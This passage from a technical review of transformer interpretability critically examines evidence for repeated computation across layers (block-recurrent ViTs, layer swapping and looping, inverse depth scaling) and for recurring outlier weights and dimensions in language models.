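Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tried this with vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They proposed that a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce a trained ViT at every depth. In symbols, for depth $\ell$ there must be blocks $B_1, \dots, B_k$ such that

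$$\mathbb{E}_x \big\lVert f_\ell(x) - \big(B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \cdots \circ B_1^{(n_1)}\big)(x) \big\rVert_F \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_j n_j = \ell$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ contains all the token vectors after layer $\ell$, $B_j^{(n_j)}$ means applying block $B_j$ $n_j$ times, and $k$ must be much smaller than $\ell$. The imitation must also use about as much compute as the original. The condition covers intermediate layers as well as the last one, because otherwise one block could perform the entire computation while the others did nothing.

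The definition does not set a value for the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and any network satisfies it if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Jacobs and colleagues mostly judge the match by how well the imitation performs on image tasks.

They choose which layers each block covers with what they call a max-cut algorithm. It scores each run of neighbouring layers by the average similarity within it, including each layer's similarity of 1 with itself, and picks the division into $k$ runs with the highest total score. For example, suppose four layers are to be split into $k = 2$ runs. The similarity is 0.9 between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 3 and 4, and 0.5 between all other pairs. Cutting in the middle gives two runs that each score 0.95, for a total of 1.90. Cutting after layer 1 gives 1 for the single layer and 0.76 for the other three, for a total of 1.76, so the algorithm cuts in the middle.

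In the 12-layer version of the image model DINOv2, the best division into two runs is layers 1–7 and 8–12. Dividing into three runs adds a boundary after layer 10, and dividing into four adds another after layer 4. The boundary after layer 7 appears in all three divisions, which is weak evidence that it is real. But the algorithm returns $k$ runs for any matrix, even one where similarity decreases smoothly with distance and there are no boundaries.

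### Raptor

Jacobs and colleagues then trained a model called Raptor to match the activations after each of DINOv2's 12 layers. Raptor has one block for each run of layers and applies it once for every layer in the run. The blocks have the same basic design as DINOv2's layers.

Training has two stages. In the first, each block learns its own run of layers separately, predicting the next layer both from DINOv2's true activations and from the block's own previous output. Training on true activations fades out over the first five of 20 passes through ImageNet. Jacobs and colleagues then connect the blocks and train them together for another 20 passes, always on their own outputs. A three-block Raptor trained only on true activations scored 3.9% on ImageNet, and adding training on its own outputs raised this to 72.7%.

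To measure performance, the researchers froze each model and trained a simple linear layer, known as a linear probe, on its output:

| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth-estimation error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
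| DINOv2 ViT-B (the original) | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S (a smaller model) | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

With two blocks, Raptor recovers 96% of the original model's ImageNet accuracy, and with three it recovers 98%. It does worse on tasks that need a correct answer for every part of the image, such as segmentation, where two blocks recover 83% of the original's score and even four recover only 92%.

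ViT-S beats every version of Raptor on segmentation and depth estimation. It is half as wide as the original, so each layer has about a quarter as many weights, and its 12 layers have about as many weights as three Raptor blocks. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that when the number of weights is limited, 12 distinct narrow layers can be more useful than three wide ones applied repeatedly.

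Raptor's blocks do not repeat exactly the same computation, either. Each block receives the number of the layer it is imitating, and a small network turns this number into scaling factors for the block's attention, MLP and final outputs. Adding this scaling raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points during development. The 96% and 98% figures therefore come from blocks that can adjust their behaviour at every step, which the definition does not allow.

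### Random divisions and swapped layers

If the bright squares correspond to real units of computation, Raptor should work better when its blocks follow them. Jacobs and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer ViT that classifies small images into 100 categories with 90.7% accuracy. They trained Raptors with two, three and four blocks using the max-cut division, and compared them with Raptors using ten random divisions into blocks of neighbouring layers and ten whose blocks mixed layers from different depths. The max-cut division was often more than one standard deviation better than the random ones.

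This is modest support, because a cut can do better than the average of the random cuts without falling at a real boundary. There are only 11 ways to cut 12 layers into two runs, so ten random cuts that exclude the max-cut one could cover every alternative. Some of these are very lopsided, with one block imitating a single layer and the other imitating 11.

Jacobs and colleagues ran a more direct test on DINOv2's original weights, replacing one, two or three layers with other layers. Accuracy held up when the replacements came from the same max-cut block and collapsed when they came from a different one. This suggests that layers within a block can replace one another, which Raptor's success does not show.

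The comparison has two problems, however. First, layers in the same block are usually closer together than layers in different blocks, so distance could explain the result. A fairer test would compare pairs at equal distances, such as layers 6 and 7, which share a block, and layers 7 and 8, which do not. Second, the comparison doesn't include deletion. If replacing layer 6 with layer 5 works no better than removing layer 6, then layer 5 isn't performing layer 6's computation, and the model didn't need layer 6 very much.

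To study where the blocks come from, Jacobs and colleagues also trained ViTs with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training, and varied the probability of skipping. Networks trained with more skipping had layers that were more similar to each other, and Raptor reproduced these networks better. This makes sense because a layer whose predecessor is often skipped must be able to process outputs from several earlier layers. The researchers left out skipping probabilities of 0.7 and above because training was abnormal at those values.

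Raptor reproduced the activations of untrained ViTs better than those of trained ones. An untrained network has learned nothing, so accurate reproduction of activations is poor evidence that a network has learned to repeat a computation. Retained accuracy on image tasks is better evidence, because untrained networks perform poorly on those tasks.

### What a trained imitation can establish

Raptor shows that a compact, repeated program can do nearly what DINOv2 does on image classification, but not that DINOv2's own weights contain that program. Raptor's blocks learned their weights over many passes through ImageNet, and nothing required those weights to resemble DINOv2's.

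A single block may also contain several operations. It has millions of weights, and it receives the layer number and a stream that differs at each depth, so it could learn to do one thing when the stream looks like layer 3's and another when it looks like layer 5's. From the outside, this would be hard to distinguish from one operation applied seven times. Researchers could test for it by looking for neurons in a Raptor block that are active at only one of its steps. If most neurons fit this pattern, the block is a compressed collection of different layers.

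Jacobs and colleagues argue formally that repetition makes a model simpler. They use Levin complexity, which measures a function by the length of a program that computes it plus the logarithm of the program's running time. A network built from a few repeated blocks has a short description, which only has to list the blocks and how often each runs. The proof assumes exact reproduction, but Raptor only approximates DINOv2. The cosine similarity between their activations is mostly above 0.7, which means an angle below about 45 degrees. For comparison, the perpendicular update in the earlier example turned the stream by only 17 degrees.

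In a larger DINOv2 model, the angle between a token's vectors at successive layers stays fairly steady within a block and changes abruptly at the boundaries, as one would expect if each block repeats an operation. Jacobs and colleagues also find that the vectors converge on their final directions, but this is less informative because the similarity to the last layer has to reach 1 at the last layer. It would also rise gradually in a stack of layers that added random perpendicular updates.

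### Phases of depth in language models

Language models show a similar division into early, middle and late layers. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) measured the similarity between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 150 short prompts. In GPT-2 small, the similarity was 0.35–0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70–0.85 in the middle half and 0.60–0.70 in the last quarter. In models with random weights, it was above 0.92 at every layer.

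The random control indicates that the phases come from training. The untrained models have the most similar layers, which shows that high similarity can be misleading.

The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the caption of another figure in the paper refers to "mock data". Pandey and colleagues also report that the phase boundaries fall at consistent depths in all three models, but this follows from their definition of the phases as the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of each model.

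Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, hypothesize four stages instead of three, with fuzzy boundaries between them. In their account, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build up features of the text. Later layers turn those features into predictions, and the last ones remove features that are no longer useful. Saying that layers in one stage do the same general kind of work is a much weaker claim than saying that they apply the same operation.

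### Deleting, replacing and exchanging layers

The simplest way to test whether a language model needs a layer is to delete it. Earlier work had shown that residual networks for images tolerate the deletion of a layer, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tried the same test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error roughly equal to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

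Lad and colleagues found much the same in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they deleted a layer or swapped two neighbours, the models usually kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, although changing the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one.

Much larger deletions are possible with some retraining. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed the run of layers that changed the stream's direction least, then briefly fine-tuned the model. Llama-2-70B kept most of its question-answering performance until they had removed 40–50% of its layers.

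These results show that models can work without many of their layers, but not that the layers duplicate one another. A layer that contributes little to a benchmark is safe to delete even if no other layer does the same thing. The fine-tuning may also teach the remaining layers to do some of what the deleted layers did.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two more specific tests. In the replacement test, one layer's weights overwrite another's, so the model runs the same layer twice. In the interchange test, the two layers trade places. Garcia measured how much each test changed the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are unchanged.

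Suppose two neighbouring layers add the small updates $a(h)$ and $b(h)$ to the stream $h$. To a first approximation, the three arrangements give

$$\text{original: } h + a(h) + b(h) \qquad \text{interchange: } h + b(h) + a(h) \qquad \text{replacement: } h + 2a(h)$$

Swapping two layers therefore does little harm if neither depends much on what the other has just written, even if they do unrelated work. Replacing one layer with the other is harmless only if their updates are similar or the difference doesn't matter to later layers, so replacement is the better test of whether they repeat the same computation.

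In GPT-2 Medium, 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs passed the replacement test, with a divergence below 0.10. The first pair failed, with a divergence of 2.60. In Qwen3-8B, the average divergence for neighbouring pairs was 1.13, so its layers are generally poor substitutes for their neighbours. Interchange did less damage than replacement in every model Garcia tested. In Pythia models, the gap between the two tests grew during training, which fits the idea that layers gradually specialise.

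However, Garcia's GPT-2 figures are inconsistent. For GPT-2's best pair, Garcia reports a divergence of 0.036 in the worse direction but an average of only 0.001 over both directions. Divergence cannot be negative, so the average as described must be at least 0.018. GPT-2 also tolerates layer deletion unusually well, so a layer may again be easy to replace only because it contributes little.

Garcia's results also confirm that similarity is a poor guide. Removing one layer from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 9.6% when the layer was chosen with a standard similarity measure, and by 2.5% when it was chosen with the interchange test. Removing three layers raised it by 24.3% and 10.2%, respectively.

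At the other extreme, *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) found layers that seemed irreplaceable. In SmolLM2-135M, replacing a layer's weights with the average of its neighbours' changed perplexity by between −0.6% and +63,419%, depending on the layer. Copying a neighbour's weights into two of the apparently redundant layers ruined the model. The study used only ten test sentences. Averaging weights is also a poor test of shared function, because two layers can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, and their average would then be nonsense.

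Wietrzykowski also reports that weights "oscillate" with depth, because the change from one layer to the next has a correlation of about −0.5 with the change after that. This is exactly what unrelated weights would give. If $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then $W_2$ enters one change with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign, so

$$\text{correlation}(W_2 - W_1,\; W_3 - W_2) = \frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -0.5$$

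The result is evidence that corresponding weights in neighbouring layers are unrelated. The layers are certainly not copies, though they could still compute the same function with their neurons in a different order.

### Running layers twice

If neighbouring layers repeat a step that gradually improves an answer, running those layers again might improve it further. The best-known attempts are by a practitioner, Ng, whose *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026) describes experiments on the 64-layer model Qwen3.5-27B. Without retraining the model, Ng ran each possible block of neighbouring layers twice and scored the results on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations. Repeating blocks in the middle of the model often improved the scores, while repeating those near either end usually lowered them.

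The best single block, layers 24–34, raised the arithmetic score by 0.120 and the emotion score by 0.090, on scales from 0 to 1. Ng then retested 397 promising arrangements on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotion questions. The best trade-offs between performance and added layers were all single blocks:

| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
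| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

The arithmetic gains amount to only two or three questions out of 120. The emotion gains are larger, but repeating layer 33 alone produces nearly all of them. This is hard to reconcile with Ng's argument that the model reasons in multi-layer circuits that must run as a whole.

Repeating layer 33 gained 0.095 on the larger question set, which is also hard to reconcile with Ng's earlier test. In that test, Ng repeated single layers, including layer 33, and no layer gained more than 0.013 on the 16 emotion questions. Either the small set was very noisy or the two tests differed in some other way. Choosing the best of 397 arrangements will also exaggerate the gains somewhat.

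Other work has found similar but usually small effects. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports "modest but consistent accuracy gains" from looping layers without retraining the model. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating middle blocks helped models that had gained layers during training. *CircuitProbe* (2026) cites gains of 5–16% on reasoning benchmarks, but the layers that helped when repeated were 7–9 in Qwen2.5-32B and 12–14 in Devstral-24B, and no known rule predicts where they will be.

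Even if running a block twice reliably improved performance, that would not prove that the layers iterate. The second pass roughly doubles the block's contribution to the residual stream, which might help in itself. A simple control would run the block once and double its update. If that worked equally well, the second pass would not be adding a further step of reasoning.

### Averaging instead of iterating

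In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for why so many layers look alike. They suggest that similar layers separately approximate the same transformation, and that adding up their updates averages out the errors.

The basic argument is statistical. Suppose each of $L$ layers produces an estimate with an error $e_i$, and the errors are independent, average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their average is

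$$\text{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} e_i\Big) = \frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\text{Var}(e_i) = \frac{L\sigma^2}{L^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

Doubling the number of layers $L$ halves the error variance. Near its minimum, a model's loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so the loss from this error should also fall in proportion to $1/L$.

To test this prediction, Liu and colleagues used about 200 measurements from the Chinchilla models, a series that Google DeepMind trained to study how performance changes with size. They assumed that the loss is a sum of separate terms for width $m$, depth $\ell$ and the amount of training data $D$, plus a constant:

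$$\text{loss} = k + a\,m^{-p} + b\,\ell^{-q} + c\,D^{-r}$$

The best fit for the depth exponent $q$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with the value of 1 that averaging predicts. The formula's average error was only 0.4%, but Liu and colleagues did not derive it from first principles. Developers also tend to increase width and depth together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turn the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turn it by a similar, much smaller angle. This holds for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers make smaller turns, roughly in proportion to $1/\ell$. There would be no obvious reason for the turns to shrink if the extra layers added new levels of abstraction. Successive updates also point in quite different directions, so the stream does not seem to follow a smooth path.

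Liu and colleagues checked their interpretation on small networks where they knew the right answer. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to match the outputs of a 128-layer "teacher" network. When every teacher layer had different random weights, the students' loss fell with depth with an exponent of about 1, and their updates resembled those in language models. When every teacher layer had the same weights, the exponent eventually rose to about 3.

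The exponent of 3 comes from approximating a smooth path with a limited number of steps. With $L$ steps, the error in each step is proportional to $1/L^2$. If the errors are independent, their total is typically about $\sqrt{L}$ times the error of one step, so it is proportional to $\sqrt{L}/L^2 = L^{-3/2}$. Squaring this gives a loss proportional to $1/L^3$.

The students of the repeating teacher also had an exponent of about 1 early in training, and this lasted longer when the teacher's predictions were very confident. Liu and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the language model results, but they say they cannot rule out other mechanisms.

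### When the errors are not independent

Real layers are unlikely to make completely independent errors. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, separate the shared part of the error from the rest:

$$\text{loss} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

Here $A$ is the average squared error of a single layer's estimate, and $C$ is the average product of two different layers' errors. If $A$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.2, ten layers give a loss of 0.28 and a hundred give 0.208. More layers cannot bring the loss below 0.2, because averaging only removes errors that differ between layers.

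$A$ and $C$ could change with depth, so the equation does not guarantee that loss falls with $1/L$. Peng and colleagues therefore trained small attention-only models to find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. As depth increased, $A$ and $C$ approached constants, and the loss fell with an exponent close to 1.

This is a useful demonstration, but the main model is designed to average. Each layer makes its own estimate from the same unchanged examples, and the model outputs the average. When Peng and colleagues let each layer build on the previous one, as in an ordinary transformer, they saw a similar but only approximate trend.

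### What would separate averaging from iteration

Both accounts can fit the block structure that Jacobs and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different roles and average out errors within each group. A Raptor block could then learn what the layers in a group have in common. Swapping two layers would not show which account is right either, because order should matter little whether the layers make parallel estimates or apply an identical step.

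The angles between updates are more informative. Under simple averaging, each update consists of a shared part and an independent error, so every pair of updates in a group should be equally similar, however far apart the layers are. If the updates follow a smooth path, neighbouring updates should be very similar and distant ones less so. If the layers do unrelated work, the similarity should be close to zero.

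Averaging would also leave a large error if the similarity were very low. For example, if the cosine between updates were 0.1, the error's squared length would be nine times that of the shared part. Averaging 22 layers would only reduce it to about 0.4 times the shared part's squared length.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions about running layers again. Suppose ten layers make fixed, independent estimates. Counting one of them twice raises the variance of the average from $0.100\sigma^2$ to $0.107\sigma^2$, and counting all ten twice changes nothing. If the layers iterate, an extra pass should bring the stream closer to the answer. The reported gains from repeating middle layers therefore favour iteration, but only weakly, because a second pass acts on a changed stream and might produce a partly new estimate.

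A more direct test would give every layer in a block the same input, the stream at the start of the block, and add up their updates. If the layers make independent estimates, the output should hardly change. If each layer improves on the previous layer's result, performance should drop, and drop further for longer blocks.

Training models that reuse the same weights at every step could also help. Peng and colleagues suggest that such looped models might keep the benefits of averaging with fewer parameters. But layers with the same weights make the same errors when given the same input, and averaging doesn't reduce those errors. A looped model could therefore benefit only to the extent that changes in the stream between steps produce different errors. If a looped model matched an ordinary model of the same width and depth, most of the benefit of depth would not require separate weights in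 each layer.

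## Outlier weights that recur in many layers

Corresponding weights in neighbouring layers are mostly unrelated, even when the layers seem to do similar work, but a few positions are exceptions. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, the attention blocks of all 32 layers have unusually large weights that write to the same dimension of the residual stream.

To find positions where outlier weights recur, researchers compare the individual entries or singular values of a trained weight matrix with those of a random one. Singular values are harder to judge, because even a random matrix has some that are much larger than others.

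### The range of a noise matrix

Take a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is no larger than $n$, and fill it with independent random numbers that have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes its singular values when the matrix is large. Square each one and divide by $n$, and practically all the results lie between

$$\lambda_- = \sigma^2(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_+ = \sigma^2(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$$

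where $\gamma = m/n$ is the aspect ratio. For a square matrix, the range runs from 0 to $4\sigma^2$. For a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, it runs from $0.25\sigma^2$ to $2.25\sigma^2$.

A network's weights start out random, so a trained matrix with values above $\lambda_+$ has probably learned something. A matrix without such values may still have learned patterns that are too weak to stand out from the noise. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a pattern must exceed a certain strength to push a value above $\lambda_+$.

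Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied the law to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention output matrices, which stayed close to the law. To check whether the outliers reflect the data, they compared each singular direction of a matrix with the main directions along which the layer's inputs vary. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the outlying directions had a cosine above 0.5 with one of these input directions, and the other singular directions matched much less well. The best match for a random direction in 768 dimensions would be little more than 0.1.

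Matrices that are not square can also have outliers below the range, which a search limited to large singular values would miss. When Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from Pythia's MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

### Heavy tails

The threshold makes most sense if a trained matrix consists of a few strong patterns plus leftover noise. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that this describes small, older networks fairly well. In nearly all the large networks they examined, including the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception, there was no gap between noise and outliers. The distribution had a heavy tail, which means that the number of values falls off slowly with size, roughly as a power law:

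$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

Training can produce such tails. When Martin and Mahoney reduced only the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 500 to 2 in a small version of AlexNet, the distribution in the fully connected layers changed from nearly random to heavy-tailed. The network also became more accurate on new data.

A heavy tail falls off continuously, so the number of "outliers" depends heavily on where the threshold is set. This problem is worse for some matrices than others. Martin and Mahoney studied mostly image networks, and the transformer output matrices that Staats and colleagues examined are much closer to noise.

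The shape of a matrix also affects its spectral distribution. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that two random matrices of different shapes can seem to differ in how heavy their tails are. A well-trained layer can therefore look poorly trained just because it is long and narrow. The paper corrects for this by cutting every matrix into overlapping pieces with the same aspect ratio and pooling the results.

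### Over a thousand outliers per matrix

An August 2026 study applied the Marchenko-Pastur threshold to the attention weights of 11 pretrained transformers. It reported that query matrices had the most outliers, and that value matrices lacked a clean separation between signal and noise in models with grouped-query attention. In these models, several query heads share one set of key and value weights, which makes the key and value matrices smaller than the query matrices.

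The study's outlier counts are suspiciously high. It found 1,392 to 1,535 outliers per layer in 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, over a third of all their singular values, and about 215 in 1,024 by 4,096 matrices. It counted 1,490 per layer in the output matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, but Staats and colleagues found no significant outliers in the output matrix of a middle layer they examined in detail in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

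The difference probably comes from how the two groups estimated the noise. Staats and colleagues used the variance of the matrix's own entries. This method errs on the side of caution, because any real signal adds to the variance and raises the threshold. The 11-model study used the median squared singular value instead:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\text{median}(s_i^2)}{1+\gamma}$$

A median is a sensible choice, since a few huge values hardly affect it, but $1+\gamma$ is the wrong divisor. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) gives the correct one, the median of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution for noise of variance 1. For a square matrix, that median is about 0.65, whereas $1+\gamma$ is 2. The 11-model study acknowledges that its formula is approximate and says the true median "differs slightly", but for a square matrix the formula makes the noise look only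 a third as large as it is.

The effect on the counts is easy to calculate, assuming that the study then multiplied its estimate by the standard factor $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$ to get the threshold. The table applies the procedure to matrices of pure noise:

| | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,024 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio $\gamma$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Median of the noise values | $0.653\sigma^2$ | $0.916\sigma^2$ |
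| Estimated noise variance | $0.326\sigma^2$ | $0.733\sigma^2$ |
| Resulting threshold | $1.31\sigma^2$ | $1.65\sigma^2$ |
| Correct threshold | $4\sigma^2$ | $2.25\sigma^2$ |
| Share of noise values above the resulting threshold | 31.4% | 13.4% |
| False outliers expected | about 1,290 | about 140 |
| Outliers reported in trained models | 1,392–1,535 | about 215 |

The 31.4% follows from the simple form that the law takes for square matrices. With $\sigma = 1$, the share of singular values above $a$ (after dividing them by $\sqrt{n}$) is

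$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\frac{a}{2}\sqrt{4-a^2} + 2\arcsin\frac{a}{2}\Big)$$

and the threshold of 1.31 corresponds to $a = 1.14$.

So a random matrix would have most of the reported outliers. Shape alone would give the square matrices about nine times as many outliers as the smaller ones, but the reported counts differ only by a factor of about seven. The smaller matrices have over 50% more outliers than pure noise would produce, compared with 8–19% more for the square ones. This excess is not an exact count of real outliers, because learned structure also shifts the median. Still, these figures are not evidence that value matrices contain less structure than query matrices.

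The fix that Hu and colleagues propose would work well here. In a model with 32 query heads and 8 value heads, one could cut the query matrix into four blocks of eight heads, giving each block the same shape as the value matrix.

The finding that query matrices deviate more from noise than output matrices is better supported. Staats and colleagues found the same pattern in three models using a different noise estimate, and the two kinds of matrix have the same shape in those models.

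### Removing the outliers

The 11-model study also tested whether the spectral outliers matter by setting them to zero in Mistral-7B. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 0.814 to 0.256. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, so guessing would give 0.25. Scores on two other benchmarks also fell close to chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen values from below the threshold did less damage, though still a noticeable amount. The study concludes that the outliers contain a dominant part of what the model learned.

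The control removes the same number of singular values but much less of the matrix. In a square matrix of pure noise, the values above the study's threshold would account for about 72% of the sum of all squared singular values, while an equal number drawn at random from the rest would account for about 13%. Removing the larger share will usually do more harm, wherever the boundary between signal and noise lies.

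The experiment therefore shows that large singular values matter, but it doesn't validate the threshold. A better test would compare the effects of removing values just above the correct threshold and values just below it, with the same total squared size removed each time. It would also repeat the random removal several times, as recommended in the 11-model study.

Staats and colleagues' removal experiments suggest that there may be no sharp boundary. In Pythia's query, key and value matrices, removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage, and the damage lessened towards the smaller values. The importance of small values can also change with training. BERT's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly suffered when they removed the smallest tenth before fine-tuning it on the task, but fell sharply when they removed them afterwards.

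Even a real outlier in one of these matrices is hard to connect to a circuit. Each matrix combines the weights of all the heads in a layer, so one singular direction can mix several heads. Also, the low-rank channels between heads in GPT-2 small mostly did not use a head's strongest components.

### Extreme entries

The 11-model study also looked for individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero, a test that does not depend on the faulty noise estimate. In a normal distribution, about one value in 15,800 is that extreme. LLaMA-3-8B's 32 query matrices contain 537 million entries, so about 34,000 would be expected by chance. In one ablation, the researchers zeroed 883,337 such weights, 26 times as many.

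This excess is too large to be chance, but the study's table of entry outliers is unreliable. Its totals equal the number of spectral outliers per layer multiplied by the number of layers, so the table probably repeats the spectral counts under the wrong heading. For a model with 32 query matrices of this size, that product is at most about 49,000, but the ablation zeroed 883,337 entries.

A matrix can have an excess of extreme entries because a few of its rows are unusually large, even if no entry is unusual within its row. Suppose a matrix's entries are normally distributed, except that those in 1% of the rows are scaled up by a factor of three. About 0.17% of the matrix's entries would then pass the test, almost exactly the share in LLaMA-3-8B.

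The study finds that extreme entries cluster in bands, along rows in query matrices and along columns in output matrices, but acknowledges that these bands still need to be compared with shuffled weights. Shuffling a matrix's entries would scatter the extreme values without changing their number. In LLaMA-3-8B's query matrices, each row would then contain about seven, and hardly any would have more than 20, so a row with hundreds would clearly be a real band.

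In the usual layout, each row of a query matrix and each column of an output matrix corresponds to an internal dimension of a single head. The numbering of these dimensions has no fixed meaning from one layer to the next, so bands of outlier weights along these rows or columns are not evidence that a structure recurs across layers.

### Dimensions flagged in every layer

Residual-stream dimensions, unlike SAE features, keep the same numbering in every layer, so researchers can compare them directly.

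The 11-model study found residual dimensions with extreme entries in the key or output matrices of several layers. It classified a dimension as persistent if the test flagged it in at least three layers, which is a low threshold. If the test flagged a random 1% of LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions in each of its 32 layers, about 16 dimensions would still count as persistent.

But dimension 1512 far exceeds it. The test flagged this dimension in the output matrices of all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B. Even if the test flagged half of all dimensions at random in each layer, the chance that at least one dimension would be flagged in all 32 would be about one in a million. This is the study's strongest finding, and it does not depend on the Marchenko-Pastur threshold.

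*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports extremely large activations in two dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B, 1415 and 2533, but not in dimension 1512. An, Zhao and colleagues trace those activations to extreme weights in an early MLP block in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025). For two older models, however, the 11-model study agrees with earlier work that used a different method. The study flagged dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base and 588 in RoBERTa, all of which Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues had already identified in *BERT Busters* (2021).

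Kovaleva and colleagues found these outlier weights mainly through layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, multiplies each dimension by a learned gain and, in BERT, adds a learned bias. They looked for dimensions whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers, and used slightly looser limits for RoBERTa and BERT-large.

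They then set these gains and biases to zero in every layer of BERT-base and measured its loss at predicting hidden words:

| Numbers set to zero (48 in each case) | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 2.30 |
| Two random dimensions in every layer | 2.31 |
| The largest gains anywhere, with their biases | 2.74 |
| The largest biases anywhere, with their gains | 3.42 |
| Dimensions 308 and 381 in every layer | 4.53 |

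The comparison with the largest gains and biases separates size from recurrence. The values in dimensions 308 and 381 are not always the largest, yet removing them does the most damage, so using the same position in every layer evidently matters in itself.

Chance during training seems to determine which dimensions hold the outliers. Kovaleva and colleagues found them in different dimensions in two published copies of BERT-base with the same design. Fine-tuning could also largely compensate for their removal. When the researchers removed both outlier dimensions before fine-tuning, average scores on a set of language tasks fell by only 1.1 points, compared with 0.3 when they removed random dimensions.

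### Large weights need not have large effects

The same experiments give a reason for caution when inferring function from weight matrices. Dimensions 308 and 381 also stood out in one of the matrices of BERT's MLP blocks, but when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outlying rows of the linear layers, BERT's performance did not change significantly. BERT normalises the stream after each block adds its output, so zeroing a dimension's gain and bias erases everything in that dimension, while zeroing a row of a matrix removes only that matrix's contribution. The large weights in these rows may be a side effect of an unusual dimension rather than the reason it matters.

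Like GPT-2, LLaMA models normalise the stream before each block, so Kovaleva and colleagues' experiment on a large GPT-2 model is a closer comparison. They zeroed the weights and biases that its MLP blocks use to write to the most important dimension, and the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. Doing the same for six dimensions at once increased perplexity more than 300-fold. Redundancy among a few outlier dimensions could explain why disabling one has so little effect, much as backup heads compensate when name-mover heads are removed.

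*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) tracks how the normalisation gains in LLaMA-2-7B change with depth. About 99% of dimensions follow nearly the same curve. Dimension 1512 is among the roughly 1% that do not, which is independent evidence that it is unusual. The paper describes this dimension's gain as close to zero in all layers, before both the attention and the MLP blocks. If so, every attention block has unusually large weights for writing to a dimension that later blocks hardly read.

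Dimension 1512 could still have an indirect effect, because normalisation rescales the whole stream and a large value in this dimension would shrink all the others before they reach the next block. The dimension might therefore serve to control the scale of the others, but nobody seems to have tested this. The description of its gain is also uncertain. Srivastava and Kanan list it among the dimensions whose gain rises before one type of block and falls before the other, which is hard to reconcile with a gain near zero throughout.

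The gains also complicate the results for key matrices, which read from the stream. Each dimension of the stream is multiplied by its gain before the key weights are applied, so a band of large weights may only compensate for a small gain. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding gain before looking for outliers would remove this ambiguity.

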